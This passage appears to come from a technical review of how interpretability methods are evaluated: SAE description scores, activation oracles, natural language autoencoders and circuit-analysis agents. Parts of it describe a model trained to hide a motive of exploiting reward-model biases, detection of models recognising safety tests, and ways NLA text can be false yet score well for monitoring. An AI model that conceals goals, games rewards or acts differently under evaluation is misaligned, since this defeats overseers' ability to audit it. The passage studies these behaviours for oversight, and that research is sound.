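The constrained directions were also not entirely random. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a completely different direction found in training. Still, the result shows that a good description score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict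 against SAEs.

### Scores that change with the settings

Researchers often use average description scores to decide which type of SAE produces the most understandable features. That comparison only works if the scores depend more on the SAE than on incidental choices in the test. To check this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, while changing one setting at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

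ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the test with a different setting. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score. It is around 0 if repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M on three of the four tests in the study:

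| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random choice of texts from one collection | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The study counts anything below 0.5 as poor. By that standard, just choosing different random texts from the same collection made all three tests unreliable for single features. Fuzzing was also sensitive to rewording, which should not matter if the meaning stays the same.

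A low ICC across collections can reflect real differences between the collections rather than a fault in the test. For example, a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both contain a broad mix of general web text. An ICC can also be low because all the features have similar scores, which leaves little variation between them to detect.

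The type of SAE affected scores much less than the settings did. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The largest share for the type of SAE was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. The order of the types also changed from one test to another. These shares are approximate, because the study used one judge, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition.

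Much of this instability doesn't show up in averages. Across four collections, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten highest-scoring features on one random sample of texts overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. So a published average may be fairly repeatable even though a list of the "most interpretable" features is not. This is a problem for engineers who pick features from the top of the list to study or modify.

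The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing descriptions does not reveal the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random samples of texts. They suggest treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the top features is less than twice what chance would produce.

### Measures that miss descriptions that are too broad

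The formula that turns a judge's answers into a score can also give a wrong description a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. If a researcher checks only the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. If the researcher instead checks only whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, "dog" scores as well as "pet".

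They turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct description and a record of which inputs it covers:

- In the missing-labels test, they remove about half of the covered inputs at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the description covers about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad.

A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures tested passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

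Balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test. In experiments on real networks, it fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons, compared with 99.8% for F1. This happens because most neurons and features are rarely active. If 1,000 texts out of one million activate a feature, and a description covers those 1,000 plus another 1,000 that don't activate it, half of what the description covers is wrong. Its balanced accuracy is still ½ × (1 + 998,000/999,000), or 0.9995, because the 1,000 errors are a tiny share of the non-activating texts. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

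The choice of texts can make even a sound measure misleading. Correlation passed both checks on randomly chosen inputs, but it failed the extra-labels test when half of the inputs were the strongest activating examples, the mix OpenAI used for its simulation scores. Tests that generate new texts from the description, like those of SAGE and SAEExplainer, have the opposite weakness and favour descriptions that are too narrow.

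### What the proposed repairs would catch

Chen would accept a score as evidence about a description only if the judge beats the best rule that ignores descriptions, on the same texts, when given the real description but not when given a shuffled one. He also recommends removing known clues in advance by cutting texts at random points and marking both kinds of text in the same way.

The shuffled control can catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of. For example, a judge might approve any marked word that looks unusual, since unusual words are more likely to activate some feature. Counting marks would not reveal this, but the shuffled control would, because the judge would do almost as well with the wrong description as with the right one.

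| Check | What it would catch | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A description-free rule on the same texts | A test whose construction reveals the answers | A shortcut that depends on the words of the text |
| Shuffled descriptions | A judge that does well with any description | A description that is roughly right but too broad |
| Random networks or directions | A score that does not depend on what the model or the SAE has learned | A wrong description of a learned feature |
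| Repeating the test with other random texts | A score that depends on the luck of the draw | A clue that is present every time |
| Missing and extra labels | A measure that cannot penalise narrow or broad descriptions | Texts that contain no difficult cases |

The checks do not replace one another. Chen points out that a clue present under every setting adds no variation, so the repeated tests that van der Ben and colleagues recommend would not detect it. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests check the measure rather than individual descriptions, so a research group needs to run them only once per measure.

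All of these checks can miss a wrong description if none of the texts contradict it. On the shop's own messages, the mistaken "refund" description of the order-number feature would beat any counting rule and any shuffled description, and score well on every random choice of messages and by all five sound measures. To catch the error, someone has to write a message, or find one outside the shop's collection, that mentions a refund or an order number but not both.

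## Can a model put another model's activations into words without inventing things?

A feature description covers one feature, but an activation combines many. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to describe a whole activation in sentences. The descriptions are readable and often get the gist right, but most of their specific claims don't match the target model's input.

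### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving a copy of the target model extra training. They insert activations into the copy at placeholder positions in a prompt and add a question, such as whether a statement is true. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

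- questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as the tone they prescribe
- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests for up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations, which any collection of text can supply

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could uncover a model's secrets. In a test called Taboo, 20 altered versions of Google's Gemma 2 give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

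An oracle usually gives an answer even when it can't determine the right one. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to training, which didn't teach it to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a rationale about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that better training conversations and activations from several layers made oracles less vague and less likely to invent things.

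A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could answer yes just because the question contains the word "Russian".

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, the model that writes the text (the verbalizer) and the one that rebuilds the activation (the reconstructor) both start as copies of the target model. Training has three steps:

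1. The researchers cut pieces of text off at random points and record the target model's activation on the last token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each piece of text and writes down what a model predicting the next word would be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This step is the warm start.
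3. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can turn back into the original. The reconstructor learns from the same texts. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start.

Claude never receives the activations, so its summaries are guesses from the text alone. Without the warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

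If h is the original activation and ĥ is the one that the reconstructor produces from the text, training reduces this loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

With h̄ as the average activation, the FVE is:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and Anthropic's finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

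### Why a false text can score well

The loss compares the original activation with the one the reconstructor produces, so the text affects the loss only through the reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every passage about cats and "cats" for every passage about dogs. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and the loss would be as low as before, but the text would misinform every human reader. More generally, Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no such score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

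Anthropic's NLAs don't seem to use a code of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on ordinary meaning. But a false statement can still help with reconstruction. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer names the wrong king, the name still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history.

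Denamganaï cites an experiment that took this to an extreme. Its researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning that they fitted the text:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
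| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. However, Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words may carry much of the information. The experiment also used only one small model.

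Reinforcement learning does remove some unhelpful text. In another run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared from the NLA's texts within 100 rounds of training. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the passage can help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

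### How many claims match the text

For Anthropic's NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, the NLA claimed that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of annals that the passage did not name.

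They also looked for signs that a claim is true. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims which appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition is useful but not conclusive evidence, since neighbouring activations have a lot in common and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, on average, but the effect was too noisy to provide more than a weak check on any single claim. Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA texts for recurring themes and look for other evidence before relying on them.

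In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One LLM judge compared each claim in the NLA's text with the source text. Another saw only the NLA's text and answered multiple-choice questions about the source, such as its topic or tense. It also had to pick the source's real continuation from ten candidates.

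| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A text can be mostly wrong and still informative because the questions depend largely on the gist. In one source passage, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names. A reader would get the wrong name but correctly gather that the passage reveals somebody's real name.

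#### Unsupported claims and the model's internals

A claim with no support in the source text may still be true of the target model. For example, Claude may have read only the first line of a poem and already be preparing to end the next line with "rabbit". If an NLA mentions a rabbit at that point, it has described something real, but a comparison with the source would count the claim as unsupported because the word isn't in the text yet. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions of upcoming text and claims about hidden computation from their percentages, but a planned word can also appear in a claim about what the passage contains. A claim can also match the source without describing what the model is doing with it.

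The error rates on checkable claims are still a reason for caution about uncheckable ones, because the same verbalizer writes both. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on checkable claims as the minimum to expect on uncheckable ones, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are similar.

#### Whether training makes invention worse

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might fall because true claims help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues applied Anthropic's recipe to three open models and found that unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points as FVE rose. In the false-start experiment, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% even for the NLA with the normal start.

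Both results may be right. Anthropic studied its own Claude models, whereas the increases appeared in open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The studies also used different judges and definitions. None of the NLAs started in the usual way in either study became more truthful as reconstruction improved, so a higher FVE is no reason to trust an NLA's claims more.

### What NLAs have helped researchers find

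An NLA can produce a useful lead despite its errors. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Because they found this evidence in the training data, their conclusion didn't depend on the NLA being right.

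The rhyme experiment tested an NLA text by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the NLA's text for the end of the first line, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

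This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme and that the words about rabbits were connected to that influence. It doesn't show that the rest of the text is accurate, and the text includes an invented phrase, "Wearing my white jacket".

#### Tests that Claude may recognise

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of Claude's responses and counted the transcript if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It happened in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

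Random false alarms are unlikely to explain the gap. If one text in a thousand gave a false alarm, then with 50 texts per transcript, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged, far more than the figure for ordinary conversations. But the grader accepted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which need not reflect a belief about being tested.

The method can miss things too. In a blackmail scenario, Claude mentioned a test more often than the NLA's texts did, probably because the method sampled only 50 tokens of a response that runs to thousands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that Claude suspects a test 20% of the time.

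#### The auditing game

In the auditing game, an AI agent investigates a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploits known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and conceals that it is doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. The agent wins if it discovers the motive.

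Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of auditing games. Agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA improved the win rate at least fourfold, but agents using it still failed at least 85% of the time.

The test conditions also favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and the explanations from an NLA on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the early training data, which included documents describing the biases, a plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

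### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a text which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. The claim about softening bad news could then be removed, or replaced by a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score, since the score changes only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt activation.

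An Anthropic experiment seems to count against this. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation, and odd answers became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured what Claude believed about the reward.

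Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit shows a causal connection, but argue that the altered activation could have worked like an added instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The state might therefore be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The experiment is also fragile, since Anthropic's researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the company's public interface.

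The argument is a convincing criticism of reconstruction scores. It is less convincing against Anthropic's case studies, because the researchers looked for evidence beyond the score in each one. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend testing a claim by editing it and steering the model with the result, which takes few resources.

#### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï measured a similar gap on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. Judges then used the NLA's text to choose between accounts. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% is a judge's performance when the texts are shuffled between conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

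For Qwen, judges scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account described. An LLM judge that used the NLA's text to tell the true account from close false ones scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Given the transcript instead, the same judge scored 92% to 100%. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19%, so the weakness is not unique to NLAs.

Those accounts were about the conversation, which an overseer could read directly. Denamganaï also tested NLAs on the model's processing, by checking whether their texts revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's texts never included the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its influence. An overseer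 therefore can't rule out an influence because it is missing from an NLA's text.

### Whose knowledge is in the text?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If an activation contains only the idea of Dallas, the verbalizer might write "Texas" because it knows where Dallas is, and a reader would conclude that the target model had already worked out the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could add such inferences, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a text.

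A related worry is text inversion, where the verbalizer infers the target model's input text and describes that. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Li and colleagues devised a test for this called PersonaQA. They trained a target model on biographies of fictional people, then gave it only a person's name and asked the verbalizer for facts such as the person's favourite food. The verbalizer had not been trained on the biographies and couldn't infer the answers from the name. Earlier verbalizers did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

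Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test for their oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Some knowledge therefore comes from the target, but not much. The target models could answer more than 80% of open questions about the biographies. The activations may explain part of the shortfall, since simple classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on similar activations reached only 25%.

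NLAs can also reveal knowledge that their verbalizers lack. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models that had been separately trained to conceal a secret word. The verbalizers, whose own training was unrelated to the secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these could be guesses based on the target model's hints, since a verbalizer could infer "moon" from clues about tides and craters. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model, which should remove much of what the two models share. Their NLA recovered the secret word for most of the altered models.

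Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA texts reveal things that the target model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's texts about its activations than when it read the document itself. A verbalizer that only repeated the document would be unlikely to give it this advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source, so a stronger reader may gain little from the NLA.

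The auditing game gives less clear evidence on this point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built its NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer started with the same implanted knowledge of reward-model biases as the target. When it described a recipe as an example of such a bias, the description could have come from that knowledge rather than from the target's activations. The description still helps an auditor learn what the model knows, but it is weaker evidence that the target was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

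Bazzani and Mossing also cite a later study by Karvonen and others on predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other methods did no better than reading the transcript.

### Attempts to reduce invention

#### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because the usual loss ignores some true information. Activations in an NLA have length 1, and for a given text z the lowest possible average error is:

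2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Here μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to the text. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the average is zero and the lowest possible error is 2. The text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is also zero. The error stays at 2, so the score doesn't reward the verbalizer for a true and useful statement.

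In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and it has to remove the noise with the help of the text. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the text "east or west" shows that the answer is east. The error falls, so the verbalizer gets credit. Its reward combines the errors at many levels of noise. These are the shares of claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

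| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun of Anthropic's recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The judge could answer questions about the source roughly as well from Flow-NLA's texts as from the others, and Flow-NLA's texts had fewer writing defects. But well over half of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues note that their reward can also favour unsupported wording, because it measures only how well the text helps to recover an activation.

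#### Rewards for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the NLA directly for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text before each activation and four continuations written by the target model, then scored the NLA's claims against them. Correct, specific claims raised the score, and false claims lowered it.

When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague, which gives an auditor less information. For a passage about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA invented a club at Loyola University Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement" and hedged much of the rest.

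Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training, worked better. Accuracy improved substantially, while the judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge in the final accuracy test, so some of the improvement may reflect what that judge accepts.

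This reward covers only what the judge can check. Under its instructions, the judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, so an NLA could become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model's reasoning.

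## Are explanations more reliable when an AI agent runs its own experiments?

An NLA writes its text in one pass and can't check whether it is true, whereas an AI agent can propose an explanation, test it on the target model and revise it. SAGE works this way on single features, and the agents in Anthropic's auditing game investigated a whole model. Researchers have also tried agents on circuits, where they can compare the results with people's published analyses.

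### Circuits and activation patching

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP processes the activation at each token separately. A circuit can be a set of these components instead of a set of features.

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". According to the published account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the end.

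Activation patching tests what a component contributes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs it on "The capital of Germany is", records the output of one attention head, and inserts that output into the same head while the model reads the sentence about Italy. The effect is:

effect = P("Berlin" with the patch) − P("Berlin" without the patch)

If the probability of "Berlin" rises from 1% to 60%, the effect is 0.59, and the head evidently passes on which country the sentence is about. An effect of zero is harder to interpret, because the head may play no part in the answer, or it may produce the same output for both sentences, for example because it only detects that the sentence names a country. The choice of the second sentence therefore affects what the experiment can show.

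### How an agent studies a component

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. They gave it 20 example prompts and one component of a known circuit at a time. The agent works in rounds:

1. It reads the latest results. For the first round, the researchers supply measurements from ten of the prompts.
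2. It states several hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It chooses experiments and gives a reason for each. It can write new prompts, patch activations, look up which tokens a head attends to, or use the logit lens, which shows what words a component's output makes more likely.
4. When it judges that one hypothesis has enough support, it writes a conclusion and summarises the evidence.

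In one run, the agent, Claude, studied a name mover head in GPT-2 small. In the first results, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the name of the person who was not giving anything. Claude proposed five explanations, including a rule about giving and a simple preference for names in certain positions. It then tried sentences with other verbs, names in the opposite order, and three people instead of two. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and makes that person's name more likely, which is close to the published account.

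Other parts of the conclusion had less support. Claude wrote that the head encodes structural information and not the identity of a name, although in its own logit lens results the head's output pointed almost entirely to one name. Claude also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

### Results on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that people had already analysed, with between 8 and 64 components each. The tasks included IOI in two models, completing acronyms, and remembering which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds.

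For comparison, a one-shot system used the same Claude model but ran no experiments of its own. It received the results of a fixed set of experiments, including patches with randomly chosen prompts, and wrote each description in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched every description from both systems to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. A separate measure compared the systems' groupings of the components with those of the original researchers.

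The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently.

The test may have been too coarse to show an advantage for the agent. GPT-5 had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from, so it could match a vague description as easily as a precise one. On the circuit with two descriptions, guessing would be right half the time.

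### Problems with grading against published papers

#### The published account may be wrong

An agent loses marks if it correctly contradicts a mistaken paper. One head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may fit the original IOI prompts better, but it is at best incomplete.

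They found a similar problem in the circuit for objects in boxes. The original researchers had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. The rate was 90% for one head and 2% for another. The single label hides these differences, and GPT-5 would have given an agent a lower score for describing them.

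#### The grade ignores the method

The agent tested its explanations on prompts that differed from the originals, which the one-shot system could not do. But the grading gives two systems the same mark if they reach the same description, even if one tested it thoroughly and the other made a lucky guess. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to refine hypotheses a major advantage that their grading could not reflect.

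#### The model may know or guess the answer

When asked directly, without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the heads in the IOI circuit and what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of it. Claude's prior knowledge wasn't obvious from its work as the agent, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and still made errors in its answers.

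Claude did not recall the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it guessed a sequence of steps much like the published one. The example prompt alone suggests that a model must link each object to its box, find the relevant box and retrieve the object. An agent could therefore write a plausible account of this circuit without learning anything from its experiments.

To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments:

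reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially when α rose above 0.7. Claude was therefore using the experimental results, since noise would not have affected answers based on memory alone. The stable accuracy at moderate noise doesn't show whether Claude relied on memory there, because the main pattern was still visible. For example, a head that puts 90% of its attention on one name still puts at least 45% there when α is 0.5. Memory could also have helped Claude interpret the clean results.

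### Testing groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. One part of a head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each part separately and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed:

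distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping the first part + change from swapping the second)

Then they checked whether each head was closer to its own group than to the others, using the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 indicate clearly separate groups, and negative scores mean that heads are closer to another group than to their own.

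| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot system (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent scored higher than the one-shot system on two circuits and lower on three, so this test shows no clear advantage for the agent either. Both systems did much better than random grouping. Their results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, each system's best run scored 0.30, well above the published groups.

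The swap test checks how a system groups components, not how it describes them. A system that put all the name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors would get a perfect score. A model that had memorized the published groups would also do well, so the test doesn't solve the memorization problem. The test covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

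### A benchmark with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids doubtful reference answers by using models with a known design. Its benchmark has 84 small models that other researchers trained to carry out specific programs. Each program determines what the model's components should do, so there is a correct answer for all 163 components. The benchmark leaves out indirect object identification (IOI) because agents might remember it.

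One of the models takes a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP marks every "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment, and writes and runs the code for it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. Finally, it gives each component one of five role tags and a short description, and works out what task the whole model performs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

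| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Accuracy on the role tags is less impressive than it looks, because this benchmark has only two possible tags for attention heads and three others for MLPs. Always choosing the most common tag for each type would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without any experiments. The component descriptions are a better measure, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

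#### Proposing is easier than testing

To find out where HyVE went wrong, Khan and colleagues rated its work on 17 components by hand, on a scale from 0 to 2. The hypotheses of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.94 for how well they followed from the observations. The plans for testing those hypotheses averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.24 for Claude and 1.41 for Gemini. Qwen averaged 1.41 for its hypotheses and 0.71 for its plans.

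One typical weak plan was for testing the attention head that averages the marks for "x". Claude hypothesized that the head reads these marks at earlier positions and computes the running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the answers got worse. This test could show that the head matters, but not how it works. Claude's final description wrongly said the head attends mainly to the "x" positions, when it attends equally to all earlier positions.

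An agent can plan an experiment well and still fail to run it. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its attempts to run code ended in errors, often because it mixed up the dimensions of its data.

The gap between proposing and testing hypotheses may be smaller than these ratings suggest. One person rated the hypotheses, whereas two people rated the plans. Those two often disagreed, and the lower score counted. The 1.94 is also not a measure of accuracy, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong.

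#### Whether testing helps

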